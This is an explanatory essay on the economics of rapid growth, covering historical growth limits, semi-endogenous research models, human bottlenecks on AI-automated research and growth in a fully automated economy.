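Even by Hsieh's numbers, more capital and labour account for most of the growth. The four economies grew by 7 to 10 percent a year, while TFP rose by perhaps 2 to 4 percent. They did little research of their own at first, and a country that already used the best available technology could not have gained as much by copying. But if machines could do the work, Krugman's objection would be much weaker even with human-limited research, because factories could produce more machines after every person already had a job.

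### What kept large countries near 10 percent?

China, the most successful large country, averaged just under 10 percent growth a year between 1978 and 2010 and never grew by much more than 15 percent in a single year. Japan averaged about 9 percent from the mid-1950s to 1973. Werker's list of countries with sustained double-digit growth includes China from 1977 to 2010 and Brazil from 1966 to 1975. Many of the others on the list were oil producers or were recovering from war.

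Research elsewhere had already supplied China with decades of technology that it had yet to adopt, so a lack of new discoveries can hardly have set the ceiling. The supply of capital is a more likely limit. A country's capital stock grows at this rate:

capital growth = (share of output invested ÷ capital per unit of output) − share of capital that wears out

Suppose a country's capital is worth two and a half years of output and 5 percent of it wears out each year, which is plausible for a country building roads, housing and factories. If the country invests 40 percent of its output, about as much as China did, its capital grows by 0.40 / 2.5 − 0.05, or 11 percent a year. For capital to grow by 50 percent in a year, the country would have to invest 137 percent of its output. A small economy can do that with foreign money, as Guyana did, but the rest of the world could not have financed that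 much investment in China.

Labour was a second limit. China's workforce grew slowly, and although hundreds of millions of people left farming for better-paid work, they could do so only once. If capital and labour each receive half of income, capital growth of 11 percent and effective labour growth of 3 percent raise output by 7 percent. Reaching 10 percent would require another 3 points from better methods. China also had to sell its exports in a world economy growing by 3 or 4 percent a year.

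Removing the labour limit alone would not have brought China's growth anywhere near 50 percent a year. In the same example, unlimited free workers would let output grow as fast as capital, at 11 percent a year. To grow much faster, the country would need to reinvest far more of its output or get more output from each unit of capital, for instance by running its factories day and night.

### The American war economy

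The United States in the Second World War is the best example of a large, technologically advanced economy growing very fast. Its real GDP rose by 17.7 percent in 1941, 18.9 percent in 1942 and 17.0 percent in 1943, a total of 64 percent in three years. At the 1942 rate, the economy would have doubled in about four years, the threshold in Christiano's definition of slow takeoff, but growth fell to 8 percent in 1944.

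Even this growth relied partly on idle resources. About one worker in seven was unemployed in 1940, and many factories had spare capacity after the Depression. Millions of women took paid jobs, and people worked longer hours. The official figures are also open to question, because the government bought weapons at prices not set by a market. The economic historian Robert Higgs has argued that measured GDP greatly overstates what the war economy added to people's welfare.

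Individual industries grew much faster. American factories made about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940, 19,000 in 1941, 48,000 in 1942 and 86,000 in 1943. Over those three years, output doubled roughly every nine months, and the count understates the increase because the aircraft were getting heavier. Shipyards delivered about 1 million tons of merchant shipping in 1941, 8 million in 1942 and 19 million in 1943. Workers also became much quicker with practice, and the labour needed to build a standard cargo ship fell by more than half.

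These industries expanded by taking resources from others. Carmakers stopped producing civilian cars in early 1942 and converted their plants to make aircraft engines, tanks and bombers. The aircraft industry added more than a million workers. Alexander Field, another economic historian, argues that productivity in American manufacturing as a whole fell between 1941 and 1945 despite the gains in ships and aircraft, partly because firms had to abandon products they knew how to make.

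The aircraft industry could draw on the rest of the American economy, and Shenzhen could draw on Hong Kong and rural China, but the world economy has no larger economy to draw on. No large country at the technological frontier has ever grown by 50 percent in a year, though no such country has had machines that could replace its workers.

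## How fast can technology advance when only people do research?

A country that is catching up can adopt technology that others developed over decades, but the world as a whole can adopt new methods only as fast as researchers find them. If machines took over most jobs, many more people could become researchers. The standard economic model of research gives an estimate of how much this would speed up technological progress.

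### The semi-endogenous equation

In semi-endogenous growth theory, which the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995, technology improves at this rate:

growth rate of A = θ × S^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of technology, S is the number of researchers, and θ is a constant that reflects how productive they are.

The exponent λ accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the rate takes four times as many researchers, because some of them work on the same problems or get in each other's way.

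The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 3, doubling the level of technology means the next 1 percent improvement takes eight times as much research. Kremer's equation for early history is the special case where λ is 1 and β is zero, so the growth rate of technology is proportional to population.

For technology to grow at a steady rate, the number of researchers has to rise just fast enough to offset the growing difficulty. If the number of researchers grows at a rate n, S^λ grows at λn. If technology grows at a rate g, A^β grows at βg. Setting the two equal gives the long-run growth rate:

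g = λn / β

When λ is 1 and β is 3, technology improves by 1 percent a year if the number of researchers grows by 3 percent a year. If the number of researchers then stops growing, the rate of improvement falls from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent after 33 years.

Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, warns against applying the formula to single countries. Luxembourg and Singapore use ideas from everywhere, so n has to cover researchers worldwide. He also concludes that better researchers probably could not substitute for more researchers indefinitely. If each year of education makes a researcher 5 percent more productive, 20 years makes a researcher about 2.7 times as productive as someone with no schooling, but the next generation, with the same 20 years, is no more productive than the last.

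### How much harder have ideas become?

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compared research effort with its results in several industries and in the whole US economy. They measured effort by dividing research spending by the wages of highly educated workers, so that higher pay for scientists would not count as more research. They then divided the growth rate of the result, such as crop yields, by this measure. If ideas were not getting harder to find, the ratio would stay constant.

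Computer chips are their best-known case. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from the early 1970s, a growth rate of 35 percent a year. About four decades later, each doubling took more than 18 times as much research effort as at the start. Research effort per doubling therefore grew roughly 7 percent a year, and dividing 7 by 35 gives a β of 0.2.

For the whole economy, research effort rose about 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, while TFP growth stayed flat or declined, so research productivity fell by about 5 percent a year. Technology improved by a little over 1.5 percent a year on average, which implies that β is roughly 3 if λ is 1.

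Crops gave a worse result, with Jones putting β at around 6 or 7 for corn and soybeans. US yields of the two crops roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, while research on better seeds for them rose more than twentyfold over four decades. In medicine, Bloom and colleagues compared gains in life expectancy with the number of published clinical trials. In the mid-1980s, each cancer trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people, but by 2006 it was just over one.

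Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, put the ratio of λ to β at about 5 for semiconductors, assuming chip research gets no help from advances in other industries, and at about a third for the whole economy. The same increase in researchers would therefore improve chips much faster than technology in general. But they note that information-processing equipment accounts for less than 2 percent of US GDP. An economy that also needs steel, buildings and electricity would improve at a rate closer to the average.

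### Past growth came mostly from changes that cannot go on forever

US income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1950, while the labour force has grown by only about 1 percent a year. If long-run growth depends on the number of researchers, and that number ultimately depends on population, then with λ/β at a third, population growth of 1 percent a year should raise income per person by only a third of a percent a year. Jones attributes the rest to changes that raise the level of income but cannot continue indefinitely.

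| Source of US growth per person since the 1950s | Percentage points per year | Why it must eventually stop |
|---|---|---|
| More schooling | 0.5 | People can spend only so many years in education |
| More people in paid work | 0.2 | At most, everyone works |
| Better use of talent and other resources | 0.3 | At best, nothing goes to waste |
| Larger share of workers in research | 0.7 | At most, everyone does research |
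| Population growth | 0.3 | Continues only while population grows |

Some of these gains have run out. Average schooling rose from about 4 years in 1900 to 13 by the end of the century, but has levelled off among Americans born more recently. Talent was put to better use largely because discrimination against women and Black Americans weakened, so more of them could take the jobs they were best at.

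Jones describes the accounting as rough. He assumed that λ/β is a third, although other values also fit the data, and he considers the 0.3 points for better use of resources very uncertain. But even a fairly large error would leave population growth as a minor contributor.

The share of workers who do research is the only item that could still rise a lot. About 20 million people work in research and development worldwide, according to a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, out of a global workforce of roughly 3.6 billion. If the share kept growing by 2 percent a year, as Jones estimates it has in the past, it would reach 100 percent in about 260 years. Automation could make the share rise much faster.

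### What would ten times as many researchers achieve?

Suppose machines take over so much work that the number of researchers rises tenfold at once, to 200 million, and then stays there. Technology was growing by 1 percent a year before the change, λ is 1 and β is 3. The growth rate immediately jumps to 10 percent. With a fixed number of researchers, the equation then has a simple solution, in which g₀ is the growth rate just after the jump and t is the number of years since:

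growth rate after t years = g₀ / (1 + β × g₀ × t)

level of technology after t years = (1 + β × g₀ × t)^(1/β)

After one year, technology's growth has fallen to 7.7 percent a year. After five years it is 4 percent, and after ten years it is 0.10 / (1 + 3 × 0.10 × 10), or 2.5 percent. By then technology is 59 percent better than at the start. It takes about 23 years to double, and after 30 years its growth is back to 1 percent a year.

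Growth fades quickly because the researchers use up the easier ideas sooner. If their number continued to rise by 3 percent a year after the jump, technology would double in just under 18 years, but its growth rate would fall back towards 1 percent. Technology would end up only 2.15 times (the cube root of ten) as advanced as it would have been without the jump. Economists call this a level effect because the tenfold increase in researchers makes the world permanently richer but doesn't permanently raise its growth rate.

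Jones calculated that if such a burst raises technology growth from its normal 1 percent a year to 4 percent, half of the extra growth disappears within about 7 years when β is 3. When β is 0.2, as in chips, this takes 112 years.

The example makes several optimistic assumptions. Nobody could train 180 million scientists at once, and if the tenfold rise took ten years, growth would peak at about 4.6 percent instead of 10. The table shows what happens if the researchers still arrive at once but more of them duplicate each other's work, or if the newcomers are only half as able as the existing researchers.

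| Assumptions | Growth just after the jump | Growth after ten years | Time for technology to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1, β = 3 | 10% | 2.5% | 23 years |
| λ = 0.5, β = 3 | 3.2% | 1.6% | 74 years |
| λ = 0.5, β = 1.5 | 3.2% | 2.1% | 39 years |
| λ = 1, β = 3, newcomers half as able | 5.5% | 2.1% | 42 years |
| λ = 1, β = 1.67, newcomers equally able | 10% | 3.8% | 13 years |
| λ = 1, β = 1.67, newcomers half as able | 5.5% | 2.9% | 24 years |

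The case with λ = 0.5 and β = 1.5 fits the historical record better than the one with β = 3. The data mainly constrain the ratio between the two exponents, so if we assume more duplicated research (a lower λ), we also have to assume that ideas get harder to find more slowly (a lower β). With both exponents lower, the initial burst of progress is much smaller but fades more slowly.

The cases with a β of 1.67 reflect a different explanation of the record. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, argue that research productivity fell partly because research expanded. The people with the most talent for research tend to become researchers first, so the average researcher becomes less able as the share of workers in research grows. Ekerdt and Wu estimated this effect from the distribution of earnings in different sectors and found that average ability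 had fallen substantially. According to Trammell and Korinek, removing the effect raises the estimate of λ/β from about a third to about three-fifths.

That helps technological progress much less when the additional researchers are people. The estimate of three-fifths applies to researchers of constant ability, but a tenfold expansion would draw in many people less suited to the work. If the newcomers are half as able, technology takes 24 years to double, almost the same as in the original example. Combining less able newcomers with a β of 3 probably double-counts the problem, because that estimate of β already includes the historical decline in ability.

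The newcomers might also be better researchers than this suggests. Jones argues that the world has missed many talented researchers because of barriers to women and poverty in China and India. Automation alone would not remove these obstacles, but if people with the ability to do research now work in other jobs, freeing them would add more to research than the table's pessimistic cases imply.

### Could a fixed number of researchers sustain steady growth?

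Some economists don't accept that ideas get harder to find in the way the equation describes. In fully endogenous growth models, a constant number of researchers can keep technology growing at a constant rate forever. The early versions set β to zero and λ above zero, so ten times as many researchers would make technology grow ten times as fast permanently. But US research effort rose about 23-fold without any such acceleration, which later versions had to explain.

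In some growth models, a larger economy makes more kinds of products and its researchers spread out across them. The number of researchers per product then stays about the same, and so does the growth rate. Bloom and colleagues tested this by measuring research productivity for individual products, such as chips and corn, where the number of products cannot dilute the research. Research productivity fell there too, which counts against this explanation.

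Research may also be impossible to run in parallel. If each experiment depends on the results of the last, additional researchers mostly wait. In the equation, λ and β would then both be close to zero, and Trammell and Korinek note that the aggregate data cannot rule out this case. If λ were 0.1 and β were 0.3, ten times as many researchers would raise growth from 1 percent to only 1.3 percent, but growth would still be 1.2 percent ten years later. Steady growth would be much easier to maintain than in Jones's model, though much harder to speed up.

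Trammell and Korinek also describe models in which the limit comes from incentives. A firm that invents a better process earns extra profits only until a competitor invents an even better one. If inventions came too quickly, each would become obsolete before the firm had recovered its costs, so firms would cut back on research. Governments could pay for the research that firms found unprofitable, so this limit is less fundamental than one set by the order in which experiments must be done.

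With a fixed number of researchers, these models predict more growth than Jones's does. But in the versions that can explain the past century, large increases in research effort have little lasting effect on growth, so hiring more scientists would not raise it to 50 percent a year.

### Are the measurements good enough?

Jones thinks the statistics probably undercount research. Starting a new kind of company is arguably research, but it rarely appears in the figures. Most measured research takes place in manufacturing, which employs less than a tenth of American workers. It is also unclear how much German, Japanese or Chinese research to include when explaining US growth.

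A constant undercount of research effort would not affect β, which depends on how fast effort grew, not its level. But if companies became more likely to label their work as research, true effort grew more slowly than measured effort, and the estimate of β is too high. If the correct value were 1.5, with λ still at 1, the tenfold increase would double technology in 12 years. TFP can miss new goods and better quality, so it may understate how fast technology grew. Correcting for that would also lower β if the missing improvements were large.

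Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* objects to the benchmark Bloom and colleagues use. They say ideas are getting harder to find when a constant research effort no longer produces constant percentage growth, but it isn't obvious why anyone should have expected that. One could equally ask whether each year of research adds the same absolute amount to technology. By that stricter standard, ideas get harder to find only if β is above 1. The aggregate estimate is 3, but the estimate for chips is not above 1.

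*Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas* accepts that returns to research have fallen but disputes that the ideas themselves are the cause. If the cause were, for instance, that scientists spend more of their time on grant applications, better institutions could restore some of the lost productivity, which would raise θ in the equation. When λ is 1, making every researcher ten times as productive would have the same effect as hiring ten times as many, and growth would fade in the same way afterwards.

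### How many researchers would 50 percent growth take?

Growth of 50 percent a year is a continuous rate of about 0.41, roughly 40 times the starting rate in the example. With λ at 1, the world would need 40 times as many researchers, or 800 million people. After one year, technology would be 1.5 times as advanced. With β at 3, each further improvement would then be 1.5³, or about 3.4, times as hard, so keeping up that growth would take 2.7 billion researchers. A year later it would take 9.1 billion, more than the number of people alive.

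In the extreme case, machines do all other work and every one of the world's 3.6 billion workers becomes a researcher as able as today's. With λ at 1, technology would then improve by 86 percent in the first year and 23 percent in the second. With λ at 0.5 and β at 1.5, which fit the past equally well, it would improve by only 13 percent in the first year. The equation therefore allows a single year of very fast progress, but only if billions of people can become good scientists at once and hardly ever duplicate each other's work.

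AI tools that make researchers more productive would have the same effect as adding researchers, and could in principle advance technology well beyond these numbers. Without such tools, output could grow by 50 percent a year for several years only if most of the growth came from capital, with machines building more machines. Research would still help, because the 59 percent improvement in the tenfold example would noticeably shorten the time a factory needs to produce its own replacement.

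## How much can AI speed up research that still needs people?

Research consists of many tasks, such as reading earlier work, choosing a hypothesis, running experiments and interpreting the results. If AI can do only some of these, the people doing the others still limit progress, however fast the AI works.

### How high is the ceiling?

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* derives this limit for AI research, and the same reasoning works for other kinds of research. AI can do a share α of the tasks, weighted by the time they take people, and only the L human researchers can do the remaining 1 − α. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is below 1 because extra work on one task can't fully make up for too little work on another:

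research capacity = [average across tasks of (work on the task)^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Suppose computing power is unlimited. The exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so as AI does more and more work on the automated tasks, their terms in the average shrink to zero and they stop holding research back. The researchers all move to the human tasks, each of which now gets L / (1−α) units of work. Only those tasks remain in the formula:

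ceiling = [(1−α) × (L / (1−α))^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)) = L × (1−α)^(−1/(1−σ))

With 90 percent of tasks automated, 1−α is 0.1. If σ is 0, the exponent is −1, so research capacity can rise at most tenfold. If σ is 0.5, the exponent is −2, so capacity can rise at most a hundredfold.

| Share of tasks automated | Ceiling if σ = 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.4 times | 1.5 times | 1.8 times | 2.2 times |
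| 50% | 2 times | 2.7 times | 4 times | 5.9 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 27 times | 100 times | 370 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 720 times | 10,000 times | 130,000 times |

The ceiling is very sensitive to σ, and nobody has measured σ well for research tasks. The paper uses 0.61, which comes from a model of automation across the whole economy, and allows for values between 0 and 0.83.

The formula also assumes that researchers can switch tasks freely, but someone who is good at running experiments may be much worse at deciding which ones to run. When σ is 0, the whole tenfold gain comes from moving people from the automated 90 percent of the work to the other 10 percent. If nobody could switch, automating 90 percent of the work would bring no gain when σ is 0, and a tenfold gain instead of a hundredfold one when σ is 0.5.

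Computing power is limited, so research would stay below the ceiling. With 90 percent of tasks automated and σ at 0.5, AI systems that do 10 times as much work as the human researchers raise research capacity 11-fold. Capacity rises 55-fold if the AI systems do 100 times as much work as the humans, and just over 90-fold if they do 1,000 times as much.

### From research capacity to technology

In the semi-endogenous example, where technology starts out growing by 1 percent a year and β is 3, a tenfold increase in research improves technology by 59 percent over ten years. A hundredfold increase achieves the same improvement in one year and doubles technology in two years and four months. But its growth falls to about 3 percent a year after ten years, when technology is only 3.1 times its starting level. If researchers duplicate more of each other's work (λ = 0.5 and β = 1.5), even the hundredfold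 increase takes 12 years to double technology.

Progress fades in these examples because the automated share stays at 90 percent. If the share of tasks that need people instead halved every year, the ceiling would double every year with σ at 0 and quadruple with σ at 0.5. With λ at 1, β at 3 and enough computing power to stay near the ceiling, technology could improve by 26 percent a year in the first case and 59 percent in the second, without slowing down, even though people would still be doing essential work. Human-limited research is therefore slow only if AI takes over new research tasks slowly or stops doing so.

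*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to estimate how quickly the human share of the work is shrinking. METR measures the length, in human working time, of the longest tasks that AI can complete at least half the time. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and the paper calculates that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the remaining human work. These figures imply that the human share shrinks more than tenfold every year. But the estimate assumes that only length makes a task hard, and it comes from 96 tasks with clear measures of success, which some research work lacks, such as deciding which question is worth a year's work.

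### Weak links in research

Jones and Tonetti apply their idea of "weak links", tasks that hold back everything else, to research as well as production. In their model, new ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and this automation speeds up the search for ideas. They set σ at 0.3 and β at 3. If automation continues at the pace of American business since 1950, growth rises to only about 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 percent a year by 2040. If people must always do 3 percent of the tasks, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5 percent a year.

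These results don't directly show what happens when factories are automated but laboratories aren't. In the model, research uses the same mix of goods as the rest of the economy, so automation affects both at once.

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) gives an example of a weak link in research. Computers invert matrices extremely quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. He concludes that AI must remove the vast majority of weak links before growth accelerates.

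If σ were exactly 1, no task would be a strict bottleneck, and much less automation would be enough. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* gives a threshold of only 13 percent of tasks on that assumption. The article still treats bottlenecks as important, but argues that fast enough automation can outrun them, as it does when the human share halves every year.

### How much research does AI do now?

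AI companies have gone furthest in automating their own research. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report Anthropic's estimate that AI did 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1 percent in March. Anthropic divided the work into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and had its own models rate how far AI had automated each one. It published only the totals, so outsiders can't check the ratings.

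If α were 26 percent, even unlimited computing power would raise research capacity by only 35 to 120 percent, depending on σ. The true gain could be larger, because AI also helps with tasks that people still lead. By May 2026, AI was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic approved.

OpenAI's report *Research acceleration* (2026), discussed by Willison (2026), describes how the company's researchers use coding agents. OpenAI said in September that it had built an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. According to Help Net Security (2026), people also had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully.

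Independent evidence suggests that the remaining human work is hard to automate. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked those papers' authors to grade the results. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of AI usage credits and further credits for running experiments. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the original authors rejected both of the agents' papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

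The agents proposed sensible hypotheses, much like the human researchers' own, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as important findings. When AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the research. They gave up their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours, and both finished with more than half of their usage credits unused.

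Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with an agent built on a different company's model, and it made nearly all the same mistakes. But two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that AI had written the results, and they may have preferred their own approach. AI companies have since released stronger models. The study is good evidence that AI's judgement lagged well behind its engineering in mid-2026, but weak evidence of how long the gap will last.

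### Can automated AI research keep speeding itself up?

If AI did all AI research, progress would speed up or fade depending on a ratio that Chan and colleagues call the returns to research effort:

r = λ / β

Suppose the quality of AI software doubles, and the effective number of AI researchers doubles with it. The extra researchers multiply the growth rate of software quality by 2^λ, while the greater difficulty of finding new ideas divides it by 2^β. If r is above 1, the first effect is larger and each doubling comes faster than the last. If r is 1, progress continues at a steady rate, and if r is below 1, it slows down.

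Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research, compared with about a third for technology in the whole economy. These values imply that progress would accelerate after full automation if nothing else limited it. But for two of the three areas, the 90 percent range extends below 1. The estimates may also be too high, because computing power grew rapidly over the same period and may have caused some of the improvement in software. However, most of them leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which could make them too low.

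*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* doesn't assume full automation, so it sets two conditions for progress to keep accelerating with fixed numbers of people and computers. Each doubling of cumulative research must more than double both the amount of research AI can do with the same computers and the ceiling that human work puts on research. In the paper's central estimates, each doubling multiplies the amount of AI research by 2.1 and the ceiling by 11. Both conditions hold in 49 percent of its simulations, a figure that reflects the range of published estimates and is not a probability. On these numbers, AI's need for computing power is more likely than its need for human work to stop the acceleration.

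In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI already improves AI research enough for progress to accelerate without more people or computing power. That would require each one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Their rough estimate since coding agents appeared is 9 percent, below that threshold, but they see evidence that the effect is getting stronger. In a note for METR (2026), two of the researchers call the calculation a loose first draft. They don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming and can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

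The need to run experiments might slow AI research even if it needed no people. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to see whether researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power. They found that researchers can do so fairly easily if small experiments are informative enough. But if useful experiments have to grow along with the largest AI models, computing power and researchers are close to perfect complements, and additional AI researchers would mostly wait for computers.

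Time is another limit. A large training run can take three months or more, and a better model can't help design its successor until its own training is finished. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by the philosopher Toby Ord, shows that progress can't grow towards infinity as a fixed date approaches unless the time needed for each round of improvement rapidly approaches zero.

### Why energy, materials and medicine are different

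Research on AI is unusually easy to automate because most of it is done on computers. An AI agent can change a program, run it and see within minutes or hours whether the result improved, and AI systems can learn from millions of such attempts. But a chemist has to make a new material before testing it, and a medical researcher may have to wait years to see whether a treatment prevents heart attacks. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow progress, in which AI gets better at improving AI, from broad progress across economically valuable tasks. Faster narrow progress may not speed up work on steel or batteries much.

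Suppose a new drug takes two years to design and eight years to test in people. If AI designs it instantly, it arrives after eight years instead of ten. AI could also design ten times as many drugs, and automated factories could build the laboratories and equipment to test them all at once. That would greatly increase the number of new drugs, but researchers would still wait eight years for the results of each trial, because more equipment doesn't make a disease develop faster. The same is true of other slow processes that researchers study, such as the corrosion of a pipe.

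Better simulations could reduce these delays by screening out designs that would fail, so that researchers need fewer experiments. AI could also extract more information from each experiment, predict long-term results from early measurements, or find improvements in the data that factories already produce. Trammell and Korinek point out that such learning from practice may depend on the size of the economy, in which case rapid growth in production would speed up research. Many improvements to production also need only short tests. A factory can try a new layout or cutting tool in a day, while a new reactor design may take a decade to prove.

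AI systems doing research would also have advantages that extra human researchers lack. Trammell and Korinek note that companies could run many copies of the most capable system, so the average ability of researchers wouldn't fall as their number grew. They estimate the stock of Nvidia AI chips in early 2026 could support about 10 million virtual researchers if software were as efficient as the human brain. That stock had been doubling about every ten months.

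Even so, Trammell and Korinek find that automating research but not production would bring only a temporary burst of growth if λ/β stays at about a third. In the long run, technology would grow half as fast as the population, up from a third as fast before automation. But the burst could last long enough for researchers to develop machines that also automate production.

### How long could research stay human-limited?

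If AI research is automated soon, human researchers may limit new technology for only a few years. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI completes months-long AI research projects by mid-2028, and they think full automation of AI research within the next few years is a serious possibility. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Research in other fields would probably take longer to automate, but AI that was much better than people at AI research might soon learn to do much of it.

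Jones and Tonetti's results imply that people will remain essential for decades. Even in their fast case, where machines throughout the economy improve like computers, people do some essential tasks until shortly before 2060. In their slower case, people remain essential well into the next century. Both cases extrapolate from past automation, in which each machine did a limited set of tasks, so they would be unreliable if one general AI system could learn most of the remaining tasks at about the same time.

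It is hard to explain why AI could do every job except research. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the agents failed to recognise when a problem was solved, abandon a dead end or plan how to use their time and money. A construction site manager needs the same skills. Trammell and Korinek also cite a study that ranked scientists and researchers as the most exposed to language models among 11 job groups. Plumbers and machine operators may therefore keep their jobs longer than many researchers.

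The assumption is more plausible if it applies to most production jobs rather than all of them. Robots could learn to assemble motors or drive mining trucks from millions of repetitions with quick feedback, while people still directed research and ran companies. Laws or deliberate decisions could also keep people in charge of research, particularly if governments feared what automated AI research might produce. In both cases, machines would have to take over most physical production before AI took over research, but current evidence from AI companies suggests the opposite order.

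Even if AI replaced the researchers, technology could still improve slowly because trials and prototypes take time. The economy would then grow much as it would if human researchers still limited new technology. If automated factories could double output every year, output would grow eightfold in three years, even with slow technological progress.

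## What happens to growth when machines replace workers but technology improves slowly?

Full automation does not guarantee fast growth. An automated economy that saved as little as rich countries do now and needed as much capital per dollar of output would grow more slowly than today's world economy.

### Saving more when workers are scarce

A hypothetical economy has a fixed workforce and unchanging technology. Its capital is worth three years of output and earns a third of income. Each year 5 percent of that capital wears out, so replacing it takes 15 percent of output. If people save exactly that much, the economy doesn't grow.

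Now suppose they double their saving to 30 percent. Capital grows by 5 percent in the first year, but output grows by only 1.7 percent, because each new machine adds less than the one before. After about 20 years, output growth has fallen to 0.6 percent a year. Growth stops when capital reaches six years of output, because maintenance then uses up all the saving. The economy ends up 41 percent larger, but its growth rate doesn't rise permanently.

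### When machines do all the work

If machines do every job, twice as many machines produce twice as much, so output is proportional to capital:

output = B × capital

B is the output that each unit of capital produces in a year. Output now grows as fast as capital, so the earlier formula for China's capital growth applies to the whole economy. With s as the share of output saved and δ as the share of capital that wears out each year, it becomes:

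growth rate = s × B − δ

Economists call this the AK model because they usually write A where this formula has B. Growth does not slow down in this model, because the thousandth machine adds as much output as the first.

When capital is worth three years of output, B is one third. Saving 20 percent of output then gives growth of 0.20 × 0.333 − 0.05, or 1.7 percent a year. The table shows how much growth rises if people save more or if capital produces more.

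| Share of output saved | Capital worth three years of output | One year | Six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.7% | 15% | 35% |
| 50% | 11.7% | 45% | 95% |
| 100% | 28% | 95% | 195% |

In the first column, output doubles in 42 years, 6.3 years and 2.8 years. These figures assume that new machines start work a year after people pay for them. If they started at once, 28 percent growth would rise to 33 percent. Even an economy that consumed nothing would not grow 50 percent a year unless its capital produced much more than today's does.

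Automation would probably change how much people save. Trammell and Korinek note that people who live mainly on wages save a smaller share of their income than people who live mainly on capital, and automation would shift income towards capital. The return on saving matters too. In the standard model of saving, consumption grows at this rate:

(return on capital − discount rate) ÷ η

The discount rate measures impatience, and η measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption to waiting for more later. If B is one third, capital returns 28 percent a year after depreciation. With a discount rate of 2 percent and an η of 1, people save 94 percent of output and the economy grows by 26 percent a year. If η is 2, they save 55 percent and it grows by 13 percent.

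### Why slow progress speeds up an automated economy

Suppose half of output goes into new capital and research raises B by 1 percent a year. The capital stock grows by 11.7 percent in the first year, 13.4 percent a year after ten years and 22 percent a year after fifty. Output grows about one percentage point faster than capital because each machine produces more. Capital growth would still take about 120 years to reach 50 percent a year.

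Progress that only makes people more productive doesn't have this effect. If machines and people are perfect substitutes, their contributions simply add up:

output = B × capital + output of human workers

Suppose machines and people each produce half of output at first. If machine output then grows by 11.7 percent a year and human output by 2 percent, people will produce only 14 percent of the total after 20 years. A better training method for human nurses would still help their patients, but it wouldn't help robots build more robots.

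Technology in rich countries has mostly improved in ways that make labour more productive, at about 2 percent a year. Trammell and Korinek explain that this kind of progress is most valuable while labour is the scarce input. After automation, improving machines would be more valuable. The same number of human researchers could therefore contribute more to growth by working on machines, even if they made discoveries no faster.

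### How much does land slow growth?

In the example with 1 percent progress, the capital stock is about 2,000 times larger after fifty years. Land and natural resources can't grow with it. Trammell and Korinek estimate the effect by giving them 5 percent of income, slightly more than they earn now:

output = technology × (machines and workers)^0.95 × land^0.05

In the long run, the economy's growth rate equals the rate of technological progress divided by land's share of income. With land earning about 5 percent of income, technology that improves by 1 percent a year gives growth of about 20 percent a year. In today's economy, where labour is also scarce and capital earns only a third of income, the same progress gives growth of 1.5 percent.

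An automated economy that grows by less than 20 percent a year gradually speeds up, because better technology more than offsets the growing scarcity of land. An economy that grows faster than that slows down, but not quickly. If half of output goes into new capital and growth starts at 50 percent a year, growth is still about 45 percent after ten years, when the economy is roughly fifty times larger.

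The limit that human researchers place on new technology matters more over longer periods. If technology stopped improving, growth would eventually stop too. In the earlier example with a fixed number of researchers, the rate of technological progress halved in 33 years. The same slowdown here would lower the long-run growth rate from 20 to 10 percent.

The formula also assumes that machines can partly make up for scarce resources. If they were poor substitutes, resources would take a rising share of income and eventually halt growth. Trammell and Korinek doubt that this limit is close. Sunlight delivers energy to the Earth's surface more than 5,000 times as fast as people use it, and the rare metals in electronics are widespread in the crust at low concentrations.

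### How cheap would a machine worker have to be?

A value of one third for B comes from an economy in which people do most of the work. An automated economy would need robots and computers as well as today's buildings and equipment, so B would depend on what they cost. Trammell and Korinek offer a simple model in which firms build machine workers once:

capital per human worker > cost of a machine worker × α / (1 − α)

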